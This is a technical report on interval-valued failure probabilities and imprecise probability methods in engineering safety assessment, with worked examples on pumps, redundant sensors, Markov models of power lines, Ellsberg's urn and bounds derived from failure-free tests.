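# Interval-Valued Failure Rates and Imprecise Probabilities in Safety Assessment: When Lower and Upper Bounds Settle a Comparison and When They Mislead

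## What an interval for a failure probability says

Reliability analysis estimates how often equipment fails, and safety assessors use those estimates to judge whether a plant, an aircraft or a control system is acceptable. The standard methods need one exact figure for each component, but for many components nobody has one. *Imprecise Reliability* (Utkin, 2003) gives the usual reasons: the system is new or exists only as a project, nobody recorded the failure times accurately, or an expert's judgement is the only source. The analyst can then state only a range, such as "between 0.0001 and 0.001". Imprecise reliability is the theory for calculating with such ranges. It extends ordinary probability, since a single figure is a range whose two ends are equal.

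### Failure rates and failure probabilities

The range may concern a failure rate or a failure probability. The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per working item per unit of time. For a non-repairable item, Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the probability that the item fails within a short period, given that it has not failed so far, divided by the length of the period, in the limit as that length approaches zero. The rate applies only to items that are still working, so if 900 of 1,000 lamps have already burnt out, a rate of 0.01 per hour means about one failure in the next hour, not ten.

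Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary*, a reference for reactor data analysts, gives a parallel definition for repairable equipment. There λ is a frequency, not a probability, so it can exceed one per year.

The failure probability, written p, is the chance of failure within a stated time or on one demand. "On demand" applies to equipment that stands idle until needed, such as an emergency pump. Such a pump may seem ready and then fail to start, or it may have been broken for weeks without anyone noticing. The distinction matters because more frequent testing catches the hidden fault but does little about the other kind of failure.

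For a constant rate, a short argument links the two quantities. Cut the time t into n equal steps. The item survives each step with a chance of about 1 − λt/n, so it survives all of them with a chance of (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As n grows, this product approaches exp(−λt), and therefore

p = 1 − exp(−λt).

If λ is 0.00001 per hour, then over 100 hours λt is 0.001 and p is 0.0009995, so λt closely approximates p. Over a year of 8,760 hours, λt is 0.0876 and p is 0.084. Over 100,000 hours, λt is 1 but p is only 0.63. Because p always rises with λ, the lower and upper bounds on λ give the lower and upper bounds on p. For example, a rate between 0.000001 and 0.00001 per hour gives a failure probability over 100 hours of between about 0.0001 and 0.001.

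Failure rates often change over time, so a published rate can mislead. According to a note to Electropedia's *failure rate* (2017), people often use the term for the mean failure rate over a period. The formula still works with a mean, but only for the period the mean covers. A bearing that averages 0.00001 failures per hour in its first 1,000 hours may have a much higher rate between 9,000 and 10,000 hours.

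### Series, redundant and monotone systems

Assessors rarely care about one component alone. The two basic ways to combine components are in series, where the system works only if every component works, and in parallel, where it works as long as at least one does. Engineers add parallel components to get this redundancy. The k-out-of-n systems lie between these two, such as a set of three sensors of which at least two must work.

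If components fail independently, each with probability p = 0.001, a series pair fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.001999, nearly double that of a single component. A parallel pair fails with probability p², or one in a million. A two-out-of-three system fails when at least two components fail, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million. The low figures for the two redundant systems depend heavily on independence. A fault that strikes both members of a parallel pair at once would raise the pair's failure probability above one in a million.

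All these arrangements are monotone, meaning that the system's failure probability never falls when a component gets worse. Huseby and Dahl (2022), in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, express the same idea by saying that repairing a component should not make the system worse. They also prove that the series arrangement is the worst monotone system of given components and the parallel arrangement is the best, excluding degenerate systems that always work or always fail.

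Many reliability texts use "coherent" for nearly the same thing. Huseby and Dahl call a system coherent if it is monotone and every component matters, meaning that for each component there is some state of the others in which it decides whether the system works. Whether a system is coherent in this sense depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. In their example, a capacitor shields an electrical unit from high voltage. At any given moment the machine runs if the unit runs, so the capacitor counts as irrelevant, although without it the unit would fail sooner. They resolve this by treating the two as one component.

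In a monotone system, setting every component to its highest failure probability gives the highest failure probability for the system. Not all real systems are monotone. Suppose a tank overflows when its inlet valve sticks open while the feed pump is running. A less reliable pump then makes overflow less likely, so an analyst who used the pump's highest failure probability as the worst case would underestimate the probability of overflow.

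### Variation between items and lack of knowledge

*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) separates two kinds of uncertainty that a range can hide. One is variability, which comes from differences among items and materials and from changing conditions. The other is ignorance of something fixed. More study can in principle reduce ignorance, but it can only describe variability better, not remove it.

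The difference affects the expected number of failures. A plant has 1,000 valves, each of which must operate once a year. If the plant's engineers know that 900 valves have a failure probability of 0.0001 and 100 have 0.001, they should expect 0.19 failures a year, even if they don't know which valves are which. If they instead know only that all the valves share one failure probability between 0.0001 and 0.001, the expected number of failures is anywhere from 0.1 to 1 a year, and the evidence gives no basis for choosing a value within that range.

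Redundancy widens the gap. Suppose two valves in parallel fail independently, given their individual failure probabilities. If both are drawn at random from the mixed stock, the pair fails with probability 0.00019², about 36 in a billion. If the valves are alike but their quality is unknown, the probability lies between 10 and 1,000 in a billion, because a bad valve then has an equally bad partner.

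### Lower and upper probability

We can define the range that the evidence allows exactly by using the set of all probability distributions that fit what is known. Philosophers often call this set of distributions a credal set. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of an urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red marble is exactly 1/3. Anywhere from zero to sixty of the marbles could be blue, so drawing blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, and the same is true of yellow.

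The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability of its opposite. In the urn, the lower probability of "not blue" is 1/3, which occurs when there are no yellow marbles, so the upper probability of blue is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. In safety work, "the pump fails with probability at most 0.001" and "the pump works with probability at least 0.999" are equivalent, so they don't need separate evidence.

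Unlike ordinary probabilities, however, the lower and upper probabilities of events that cannot happen together need not add up. Blue and yellow each have lower probability 0, yet "blue or yellow" has probability exactly 2/3, because no single distribution puts both colours at their minimum. An urn with no blue marbles has sixty yellow ones. For such events, the sum of the lower probabilities can be less than the lower probability of the combined event but never more, and the sum of the upper probabilities can be more than the upper probability of the combined event but never less.

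*Imprecise Reliability*, by Coolen and Utkin, shows how large the effect is with real equipment. Of 400 pumps in eight American pressurised water reactors, 6 failed to run normally throughout 1972. From these data and very few further assumptions, Coolen and Utkin calculate lower and upper probabilities for each possible number of failures among 400 similar pumps in the next year. For exactly six failures, these are 0.0568 and 0.2273. The lower probabilities they list, for zero to seventeen failures, add up to about 0.50 and the upper ones to nearly 2, while the true probabilities of all possible numbers of failures add up to 1. An assessor who wants the chance of at most one failure can add the entries for zero and one, but the result, 0.0306 to 0.0694, is a safe range that may be wider than necessary. The exact bounds need a separate calculation.

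Coolen and Utkin's example of failure modes nobody has yet seen is closer to a safety assessor's worries. A manufacturer has recorded 200 failures of a product, of five different kinds. The upper probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is 5/200. For any two new kinds named in advance, it is 2/200. The upper probabilities of three such pairs, with no kind in common, add up to 6/200, which is more than the 5/200 for all new kinds together. This would be a contradiction if they were single probabilities, but as upper probabilities they mean that any one pair could have a probability as high as 2/200, though not all three at once. The lower probabilities are all 0, because the records contain no positive evidence that new kinds of failure can occur.

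### Frequencies and prices

Coolen and Utkin describe two ways to interpret the bounds. On the frequency interpretation, the bounds enclose the long-run share of occasions on which the event happens. If a pump's failure probability on demand lies between 0.0001 and 0.001, a million demands should result in between about 100 and 1,000 failures.

The other interpretation treats the bounds as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays £10,000 if the pump fails on its next demand and nothing otherwise. The lower probability sets the most a person would pay for the ticket, here £1, and the upper probability sets the least they would sell it for, here £10. At £5 they would neither buy nor sell. Someone with a single probability would have the same price for buying and selling. Ferson and colleagues, following the statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book set out the theory, add that a gap between the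 two prices is not irrational.

The rules also follow from the prices. Selling the ticket for £10 leaves the seller £10 ahead if the pump works and £9,990 behind if it fails. Paying £9,990 for a ticket that pays £10,000 if the pump works has the same result. So a lowest selling price of 0.001 on failure requires a highest buying price of 0.999 on success. In the urn, a cautious buyer will pay nothing for a ticket on blue alone or yellow alone, but will pay up to two-thirds of the prize for both together, because the pair wins on sixty of the ninety marbles.

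The choice of interpretation depends mostly on whether there are events to count. A frequency interpretation suits a mass-produced valve that has been through thousands of demands. For a one-off installation whose operators hope never to see a failure, a long-run frequency is hard to picture, but people can still say what risk they would take on and at what price. The betting interpretation also doesn't require one true probability between the bounds, which sensitivity ranges assume and imprecise probability does not.

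### What a printed range may be

A data sheet that gives a failure probability as "0.0001 to 0.001" seldom explains the two numbers, and such a range can arise in at least four ways.

An interval for a failure probability may describe a physical range. For example, if the probability is 0.0001 at 20 °C and 0.001 at 60 °C, every value between is correct at some temperature. Utkin describes a similar ambiguity when experts give an interval for a lifetime, such as the time by which a tenth of the items will have failed. An expert may mean that one value in the interval is the true one, or that all of them are. Utkin finds that experts more often mean one true value, so a reader who assumes this will usually be right but will occasionally make a serious error.

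An interval for a failure probability may be a confidence interval. Three failures in 8,000 demands give a 90% confidence interval of about 0.0001 to 0.001. Idaho National Laboratory explains that the 90% describes the procedure, which produces an interval containing the true value for nine out of ten data sets. Any particular interval either contains the true value or does not, and the true value can lie above the upper end. The laboratory distinguishes a confidence interval from a 90% credibility interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the analyst's earlier beliefs and the data. The two intervals can have the same endpoints, and it is not always clear from a data sheet which one is given.

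The range may also be the spread of expert opinion, such as from the lowest to the highest of five engineers' best guesses. The true failure probability may lie outside it. Adding a sixth engineer's guess can widen this range but never narrow it, whereas more test demands tend to narrow a confidence interval.

Finally, the two numbers may be the lower and upper probability from a set of distributions. They then only summarize the set. In the urn, the ranges for blue and yellow, each 0 to 2/3, don't show that the two shares always add up to 2/3. When the unknown is a whole lifetime distribution rather than the probability of one event, analysts often bound it with a pair of curves called a probability box.

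Suppose an operator wants to install a standby pump with this data sheet in a boiler room at 60 °C. If the numbers are the physical range above, the pump's failure probability there is known to be 0.001. If they are lower and upper probabilities that hold at any temperature up to 60 °C, then 0.001 is the highest value consistent with the evidence, and the actual figure may be a tenth of that. If they are engineers' guesses, the operator has to find out whether any of the engineers had hot rooms in mind. If they are a confidence interval from 8,000 demands at all kinds of sites, the failure probability in a hot room may be well above the upper end. For example, if all three failures came from the 1,000 demands made in hot rooms, the best estimate for a hot room is 0.003, with a 90% confidence interval from about 0.0008 to 0.0078. The upper end of that interval is nearly eight times the highest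 figure on the data sheet.

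## Sensitivity analysis and imprecise probability

An operator who accepts 0.0001 to 0.001 as the limits of the evidence about a pump may think that the pump has one true failure probability in that range, which nobody has measured precisely enough. Or the operator may think that the evidence supports no single figure, and that the range is all anyone can responsibly state. The arithmetic is the same under both views for a single pump, but the results can differ greatly for several components or decisions.

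### Walley and Levi

Walley drew this distinction in the 1991 book, separating cases with a "correct" but unknown probability from cases of indeterminacy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* explains two sources of imprecision in Walley's theory. Incompleteness arises when a person has an opinion but lacks the time, self-knowledge or computing power to state it exactly. Indeterminacy arises when information is missing or conflicting, so the person has no preference between two bets, though they do not seem equally good either. An engineer with one good test report on a pump and one bad one may be in that position, and more careful thought won't produce an exact figure.

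In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1985) made a similar distinction using the statistician I. J. Good's image of a black box. Levi describes "strict Bayesians" as holding that a rational person must use exactly one probability distribution in any given deliberation. If they write down a set of distributions, they are listing guesses about which one the box contains, much as a physicist reports a measurement with an error margin. Levi himself thinks the box may contain several distributions, and that a rational person may use any of them to calculate expected values.

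Levi used "imprecise" for the strict Bayesian's range, which this report calls a sensitivity range, and "indeterminate" for what this report calls imprecise probability. Current usage nearly reverses Levi's. For example, *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (Škulj, 2022) uses "imprecision" for situations that no particular probabilistic model adequately describes, which is close to Levi's indeterminacy.

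Levi objects that strict Bayesians blame every refusal to state a precise probability on poor memory, mistakes or incomplete self-knowledge. Everyone in the dispute agrees that people have these limits, but Levi argues that a person may also refuse out of "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence does not warrant one. He thinks even superhuman reasoners should sometimes refuse for this reason.

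### What each reading commits the analyst to

An analyst who treats the range as a sensitivity range must assume that this pump has one failure probability, which enough testing would reveal. Every calculation and decision involving the pump must use the same value, so the analyst can't rely on 0.0002 for one and 0.0009 for another. Assuming a single value often makes the answer more precise, because it rules out combinations in which the same unknown takes two values at once.

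Imprecise probability drops the claim that one member of the set is the right one, but the analyst must keep every distribution that fits the evidence, including the inconvenient ones, and may not average them. *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Krak, De Bock and Siebes, 2016) contrasts this with the Bayesian practice of putting probabilities on the candidates, which produces a single averaged model. For the parallel pair of like valves of unknown quality, the evidence allowed anything from 10 to 1,000 failures in a billion. A uniform distribution over the valves' range of 0.0001 to 0.001 gives a single figure of 370 in a billion, which hides that spread.

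### Where the numbers agree

For one quantity at a time, the choice of interpretation does not affect the bounds. Miranda explains that any consistent set of buying and selling prices corresponds to a set of ordinary probability distributions, and the lowest and highest expected values over that set equal those prices. An analyst who rejects the idea of a true distribution can therefore calculate as if there were one, by searching the set for the smallest and largest expected values. Miranda warns that, when updating on new evidence, the equivalence holds, roughly speaking, only for finitely many categories.

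The two readings also agree for monotone systems with many components. Suppose each sensor in the two-out-of-three set now has a failure probability between 0.0001 and 0.001, and the sensors fail independently once those probabilities are fixed. (Dependence between components would change the bounds on either reading.) If all three sensors have the same failure probability, the system's failure probability is between about 0.03 and 3 in a million. If their probabilities may differ, the worst case is still all three at the upper bound and the best case all three at the lower, so the system's bounds are the same. The analyst can therefore compute them without deciding whether the sensors share one unknown value, or whether a true value exists at all.

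### The two-channel monitor

A monitor that compares two measuring channels and shuts the plant down when exactly one of them has failed is not a monotone system. Each channel has a failure probability between 0.1 and 0.9. That range is very wide, but a channel left uninspected for 100,000 hours, a little over eleven years, would have roughly this range if its failure rate were between 0.000001 and 0.000023 per hour.

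Suppose both channels have the same unknown failure probability p, between 0.1 and 0.9, and fail independently given p. The monitor trips if exactly one channel fails, so the trip probability is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.18 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, so an analyst who checked only the endpoints would report a trip probability of exactly 0.18. But the trip probability rises to 0.50 at p = 0.5, so the correct range is 0.18 to 0.50.

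Suppose instead that the channels have failure probabilities p and q, which may differ. The trip probability is then

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

For a fixed q this is a straight line in p, with slope 1 − 2q, so its extremes lie at the ends of p's range. The same is true with p and q exchanged, which leaves four corners to check. The result ranges from 0.18, when both values are 0.1 or both are 0.9, to 0.82, when one is 0.1 and the other 0.9. If the plant can tolerate a trip probability of 0.6, the monitor passes under the assumption of a shared p but may fail without it.

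*Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) states that independent repetition of an experiment is a weaker assumption than having exactly the same probabilistic model for every repetition. Two channels can fail independently and each have the range 0.1 to 0.9, but it is a mistake to assume that they therefore have the same value in that range. A sensitivity analysis can handle this by giving each channel its own unknown true value, and it then also produces 0.82.

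Bounds can also mislead because of the arithmetic alone. If p lies between 0.1 and 0.9, calculating 2p(1 − p) piece by piece gives 2 × (0.1 to 0.9) × (0.1 to 0.9), or 0.02 to 1.62, and the upper end is too large to be a probability. This happens because p appears twice in the formula, and the piecemeal calculation lets it be 0.9 in one place and 0.1 in the other. *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) identifies such repeated variables as a reason why safe bounds are often wider than necessary. Rewriting the formula so that p appears only once can fix this: 2p(1 − p) equals 0.5 − 2(p − 0.5)², which gives the correct range of 0.18 to 0.50.

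The monitor's bounds depend on whether the channels share a value because the range for p and q extends to both sides of 0.5, where the slope 1 − 2q changes sign. If each channel had a failure probability between 0.0001 and 0.001, a worse channel would always make a trip more likely, and the trip probability would run from about 0.0002 to 0.002 whether or not the channels shared a value. For rare failures in a simple system, the distinction often matters little. It becomes serious over long periods without inspection, or where one component's failure hides or cancels another's.

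### Sensitivity analysis on the bounds themselves

Ferson and Tucker define "sensitivity analysis" more broadly, as any study of how a model's results depend on its inputs. By that definition, calculating with bounds is already a sensitivity analysis. Rerunning a simulation with a different distribution or truncation point tests a handful of alternatives, whereas a calculation with probability boxes covers every alternative inside the bounds in one pass, provided the analyst knows the model's formula. If the model is a computer program that the analyst can only run and observe, sampling its output gives an approximation that is not guaranteed to cover every alternative.

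A sensitivity analysis performed on the bounds is called pinching. The analyst hypothetically reduces the uncertainty in one input and sees how much the output range narrows. The analyst can replace the input with a single value, replace it with one exact distribution so that only real variability remains, or remove the variability and keep the ignorance. An input whose pinching narrows the result a lot is a good candidate for further testing.

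The choice of hypothetical value can matter more than one would expect. The monitor is a bad case of this when its channels differ, so that the starting range is 0.18 to 0.82, and q is pinched.

| Value assumed for q | Range of the trip probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | exactly 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 to 0.82 |

Learning that q is 0.5 would remove all the uncertainty, but learning that it is 0.1 would remove none. An analyst who pinched q only to its midpoint would wrongly conclude that testing the second channel always removes the uncertainty. If the two channels share one value, an exact measurement of either channel fixes the trip probability. The assumption that they share a value therefore affects the test budget as well as the bounds.

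### Rates that may change over time

The same question arises when one component has an unknown rate over a long period, because the rate may or may not stay the same. Engineers often model repairable equipment as a Markov chain, a system that moves between a few states at stated rates, with its next move depending only on its present state. Troffaes, Gledhill and colleagues (2015), in *Using imprecise continuous time Markov chains for assessing the reliability*, model two power lines, A and B, this way. The four states are both lines working, only A working, only B working, and neither working.

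Troffaes and colleagues assume that each line fails on its own 0.32 to 0.37 times a year, and that an event such as a landslide disables both lines 0.19 to 0.24 times a year. Repair rates lie between 730 and 1,460 a year, which correspond to mean repair times of twelve and six hours. They let each rate vary in any way within its interval, even depending on the system's history, because wear, weather and earlier repairs affect real equipment. They find that both lines are down at the same time for a total of between 5.7 and 14.4 hours over ten years.

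A more traditional analyst would assume that every rate is constant but unknown. The set of models whose rates may change includes these constant-rate models as a special case. Krak and colleagues illustrate this with two possible tables of rates and a given starting distribution. If rates are constant, the set has two members. If they may change over time, it also includes a model for every moment at which the system might switch from one table to the other. If they may also depend on history, it includes models that follow one table after a certain past and the other table after a different past. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so enlarging the set cannot raise the lower bound or reduce the upper bound.

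Letting the rates vary over time does not change the bounds for the power lines. Holding every failure rate at its highest value and both repair rates at their lowest gives the upper bound of 14.4 hours, and the opposite setting gives the lower bound of 5.7 hours. Faster failures and slower repairs make a total outage more likely at every moment, so this is another monotone case, and varying the rates within their intervals cannot push the result outside these bounds.

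Krak and colleagues also give an example in which the lower bound depends on whether a rate is constant or may change over time. The example is abstract, but it fits a unit that waits to enter service, then works, then fails for good. Suppose the unit costs 1 a day while waiting, nothing while working, and 2 a day once failed. It enters service at an unknown rate between 0.01 and 0.5 per day, then fails at a rate of 0.01 per day. The lowest expected cost they calculate for a given day is the same in both cases until about day 6.6, because the fastest entry into service gives the lowest cost. After that the two costs differ, and by day 100 the lowest expected cost is about 0.90 if the entry rate is constant and 0.58 if it may change.

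The lower figure, 0.58, comes from a rate that stays at 0.01 until about 6.6 days before the end and then jumps to 0.5. A unit still waiting at that point probably enters service, and it then has little time left to fail. A constant rate can't produce this combination because it is either slow or fast throughout. The 0.58 figure is realistic only if something could make the rate jump like that. If the analyst has good reason to think nothing could, 0.90 is the better lower bound.

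Whether constant and varying rates give different bounds depends on the question as well as on the set of rates. Krak (2022), in *Hitting Times for Continuous-Time Imprecise-Markov Chains*, proves that the bounds on the expected time to reach a given set of states, such as the expected time to failure, are the same whether the rates are constant, change over time or depend on history. When the question concerns a fixed date, the worst rate depends on how much time is left, but without a date the outlook from a given state is the same whenever the system gets there, so the worst rate is too. Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak (2026), in *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, use the corresponding result for systems that move in discrete steps, where it also covers the probability of ever reaching those states.

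These results require that the analyst can choose the rates out of one state without restricting the rates out of any other. Troffaes and colleagues give an example that breaks this condition, a two-state system with the same unknown rate a in both directions. If the states are "working" and "failed", the system spends a/(a + a) of its time failed in the long run, which is one half whatever a is. If the two rates can instead differ, and each can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 per day, the share can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. As with the monitor, the range for each rate is the same in both cases, and the answer depends on whether the two rates must be equal.

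Krak and colleagues find that the constant-rate set, though the smallest and simplest, is usually the hardest to use. The best or worst constant rate may lie inside the interval, as in their example after day 6.6, and a brute-force search becomes unmanageable as states are added. If the rates can vary over time, the analyst can work in short time steps and solve a simple problem at each one. Published bounds therefore often come from the larger, varying-rate set even where nobody believes that the rates vary. Such bounds are safe, but Krak and colleagues warn that they will probably be too wide for anyone who is convinced that the rates are constant.

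### Ellsberg's urn

All the differences so far come from using a larger or smaller set of models, and someone who believes in one true model could accept all those differences. Krak interprets these sets of Markov chains as sensitivity analysis. Levi's distinction appears when two people hold the same set of distributions but disagree about what it permits.

The urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red, comes from a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. A person makes two separate choices between bets with the same prize. The first choice is between red and blue, and the second is between "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow". Many people choose red in the first and "blue or yellow" in the second, the two bets whose chances of winning they know (1/3 and 2/3).

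No probability distribution makes both of these choices the better bet. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring red to blue requires r > b, while preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Katie Steele concluded in 2007 that if people had a single probability for blue and were merely unsure what it was, some distribution in the set would account for their choices, and none does. A sensitivity range for b therefore cannot explain the usual pattern, even if it covers every possible value from 0 to 2/3.

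Levi can explain it. In each choice, some permissible distributions favour one bet and some favour the other, so expected value does not settle it. The person may then use another criterion, such as the worst case. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and zero for blue, and it is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Levi sees no obligation to use the same distribution for both choices if they come up separately. If the person faces them together, red plus "blue or yellow" loses its worst-case advantage, because that pair and blue plus "red or yellow" each win exactly one prize whatever the colour.

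The usual choices do not prove that people reason as Levi describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a rival explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in which people suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it. That suspicion can produce the same pattern with ordinary probabilities. Some experiments have also found the pattern less often than its fame suggests. Still, Steele's argument depends only on the algebra. Anyone who defends both choices as rational when the urn is not rigged has given up the claim that one unknown distribution lies behind them.

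Safety decisions can have the same structure. Suppose an operator runs the same model of pump at two sites. It declines to buy a spare at one site, which makes sense only if the failure probability is below 0.0003, and pays for weekly testing at the other, which makes sense only if the probability is above 0.0006. On the sensitivity reading, which assigns the model a single failure probability, at least one of these decisions is wrong, though nobody knows which. On Levi's reading, each may be permissible if the operator makes them separately, but his test would exclude the pair if the operator makes them together, because the pair is not best under any single probability. An auditor might find it odd that the result depends on whether the operator makes the decisions separately or together.

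### Which model applies

An analyst can start by asking whether a long enough test would converge on a single failure rate. For a mass-produced valve in steady conditions it would, and a sensitivity range is a reasonable way to describe uncertainty about that rate. For a one-off plant, or where two good sources of evidence conflict, nobody can describe such a test, and an analyst who assumes a true value goes beyond the evidence.

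When an unknown has a true value and appears more than once in the model, the analyst should ask whether the components share that value. The same design and production batch are evidence that they do, but a hot room or a different maintenance crew is enough to make their values differ. It is often quickest to calculate with both shared and separate values, because for a monotone system the results will match and the question need not be settled.

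A sensitivity analysis should also consider whether the failure rate can drift with wear, season or repair history. If it can, Krak's result shows that assuming a constant rate is still harmless when assessing the average time until the system fails, as long as the rates out of each state can vary separately. The assumption may not be harmless when assessing the system's state on a particular date.

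Finally, if the people using the range will make several decisions with it, the analyst can look for one value in the range under which all of those decisions would be reasonable. If no such value exists, the users are not treating the range as bounds on one true number, whatever the assessment calls it, and they should either revise a decision or openly defend their looser interpretation of the range.

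## Obtaining the bounds from few or no failures

If a standby pump starts on all 1,000 test demands, dividing failures by demands gives a failure probability of zero, which is not credible. A pump that fails on average once in 2,000 demands has a 61% chance of producing the same record. The record makes high failure probabilities implausible but cannot distinguish small ones from very small ones, so analysts need a way to derive bounds from it.

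The main methods all assume that the test demands resemble real ones, that each demand has the same failure probability p, and that the outcomes are independent. They differ in what the analyst must add to the test record.

### The classical confidence limit

If each demand fails with probability p, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The classical upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to some small number α. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives p = 1 − α^(1/n), which is very close to

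−ln(α)/n

when n is large. For 95% confidence α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so the limit is three divided by the number of demands. The pump's limit is 0.003. If it had failed once in the 1,000 demands, the limit would be 0.0047.

As with any confidence interval, the 95% describes the procedure, not this particular pump. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the true failure probability were above the limit, a failure-free record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. The method neither needs nor uses an earlier opinion about the pump, so a prototype and a design with thirty years of good service get the same limit from 1,000 failure-free demands.

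### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Bayesian analysts express earlier opinion as a prior distribution for p and update it on the record. With few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and an analyst who knows nothing about the equipment has no good reason to choose one prior over another.

Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, introduces the difficulty with Walley's example of a bag of coloured marbles, from which six draws give three blue, two green and one red. A common Bayesian estimate of the probability that the next marble is red uses a uniform prior, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary draw of each colour. The estimate is 2/9 with three colours, 2/8 if the analyst sorts marbles only into "red" and "not red", and 2/16 if the bag might hold ten colours. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) raises the same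 problem of grouping, which also matters for failures, since one engineer may record "started late" as a separate category and another may not.

Walley's solution is to add a fixed number s of imaginary draws without saying how the colours divide them. If none of them is red, the probability of red is 1/(6 + s), and if all of them are, it is (1 + s)/(6 + s). In general, after k failures in n demands, the next demand fails with probability between

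k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s),

however many other categories there are. Formally, the set of distributions contains every Dirichlet distribution (a standard family of distributions for the shares of several categories) with total weight s. If t is the expected share of failures before the test, the updated value is (k + st)/(n + s), and letting t run from 0 to 1 gives the two bounds.

For the pump, k is 0 and n is 1,000. The lower bound is 0, and the upper bound is 0.0010 if s is 1 and 0.0020 if s is 2. The width of the interval is s/(n + s), so doubling s doubles the testing that the analyst needs to reach a given width.

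Coolen and Utkin report that Walley recommended s = 1 or 2 because the results then agree with classical statistics. For the pump, the least favourable prior with s = 1 gives a 95% upper limit for p of 0.0030, exactly the classical figure. With s = 2 the least favourable limit is 0.0047, about what the classical method gives after one failure. The two values also correspond to priors that Bayesians often use when they know little. For a record of successes and failures, the 2009 paper lists s = 1 for a prior proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys and s = 2 for the uniform prior. The bounds from s = 2 therefore enclose the answers from both priors.

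Neither value suits an analyst who has prior information. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) considers analysts who can put bounds on the expected share t, and concludes that s = 2 then makes the estimates fall too fast after zero counts. Suppose engineers are sure that t is at most 0.01. With s = 2, 100 demands without a failure cut the upper bound from 0.01 to 0.02/102, or about 0.0002, a fiftyfold reduction. Yet a pump with a failure probability of 0.01 would get through 100 demands without a failure more than a third of the time, so the evidence does not justify nearly so large a cut. A larger s makes the upper bound fall more slowly.

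### Nonparametric predictive inference

A third approach uses no prior distribution and no s, and it predicts the outcomes of future demands directly instead of estimating p. Coolen (2011), in *Nonparametric predictive inference in reliability and risk*, builds it on Bruce Hill's assumption that if n measurements divide a line into n + 1 intervals, the next measurement is equally likely to fall in each of them.

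To apply this to successes and failures, Coolen supposes that each demand has a hidden position on a line and fails if that position is beyond an unknown threshold. One can think of the position as the difficulty of the start, which cold oil or low voltage increases. The pump's 1,000 successful demands divide the line into 1,001 intervals. In 1,000 of these, the next demand is sure to succeed, because a harder demand has already succeeded. The last interval, beyond the hardest demand so far, contains the threshold, so a demand there may succeed or fail. The next demand therefore fails with probability between 0 and 1/1,001, the same bounds as in the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1.

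The advantage appears when the question covers many future demands. Coolen's general formula implies that after n demands without failure, the lower probability that the next m also pass without failure is n/(n + m), and the upper probability is 1. For the pump, the lower probability is 0.99 for the next ten demands but only 0.5 for the next 1,000, as it is whenever m equals n.

Six of the 400 reactor pumps of 1972 failed. The method puts the probability that the next similar pump fails within its year between 6/401 and 7/401, or 0.0150 to 0.0175. For the probability of at most one failure among 400 similar pumps, Coolen's formula gives exact bounds of 0.0345 and 0.0617. Adding the entries for zero and one failure gave wider bounds, 0.0306 and 0.0694, because the unknown threshold has a single position, but adding separate bounds allows it to differ between the two cases.

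### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors of safety equipment usually know something about its quality from its design, its manufacture and the record of similar products, but seldom enough to justify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only the part of the prior that they can defend. In its simplest form, the assessor states only a probability θ that p is no greater than some small value ε, usually the engineers' design goal. Many priors fit this belief, and after the test the assessor reports the least favourable result that any of them gives.

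Suppose the claim is that p is at most b, where b is less demanding than ε. The worst prior follows from four steps.

1. The belief fixes a probability of θ on values up to ε. All of these support the claim, so the worst prior places them where the clean record was least likely. That is at ε itself, because a better pump would be more likely to produce a clean record.
2. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies above ε. Any of it between ε and b would also support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there.
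3. Above b, the worst prior places the remainder where the clean record was most likely, so that the test does as little as possible to discredit it. That is just above b.
4. Bayes' theorem then weighs each of the two points by its chance of producing n clean demands.

The lowest possible probability of the claim after the test is therefore

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

This matches the formula that Zhao and colleagues prove for failure-free testing. Assessors call the result their confidence in the claim. It is a probability that the claim is true, unlike classical confidence.

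Suppose that engineers are 90% sure, before testing, that the pump fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and that they want to claim a failure probability of at most 0.001. Then θ is 0.9, ε is 0.0001, b is 0.001 and n is 1,000. The chance of a clean record is 0.9048 at ε and 0.3677 at b, so the confidence is

0.9 × 0.9048 / (0.9 × 0.9048 + 0.1 × 0.3677) = 0.8143 / 0.8511 = 0.957.

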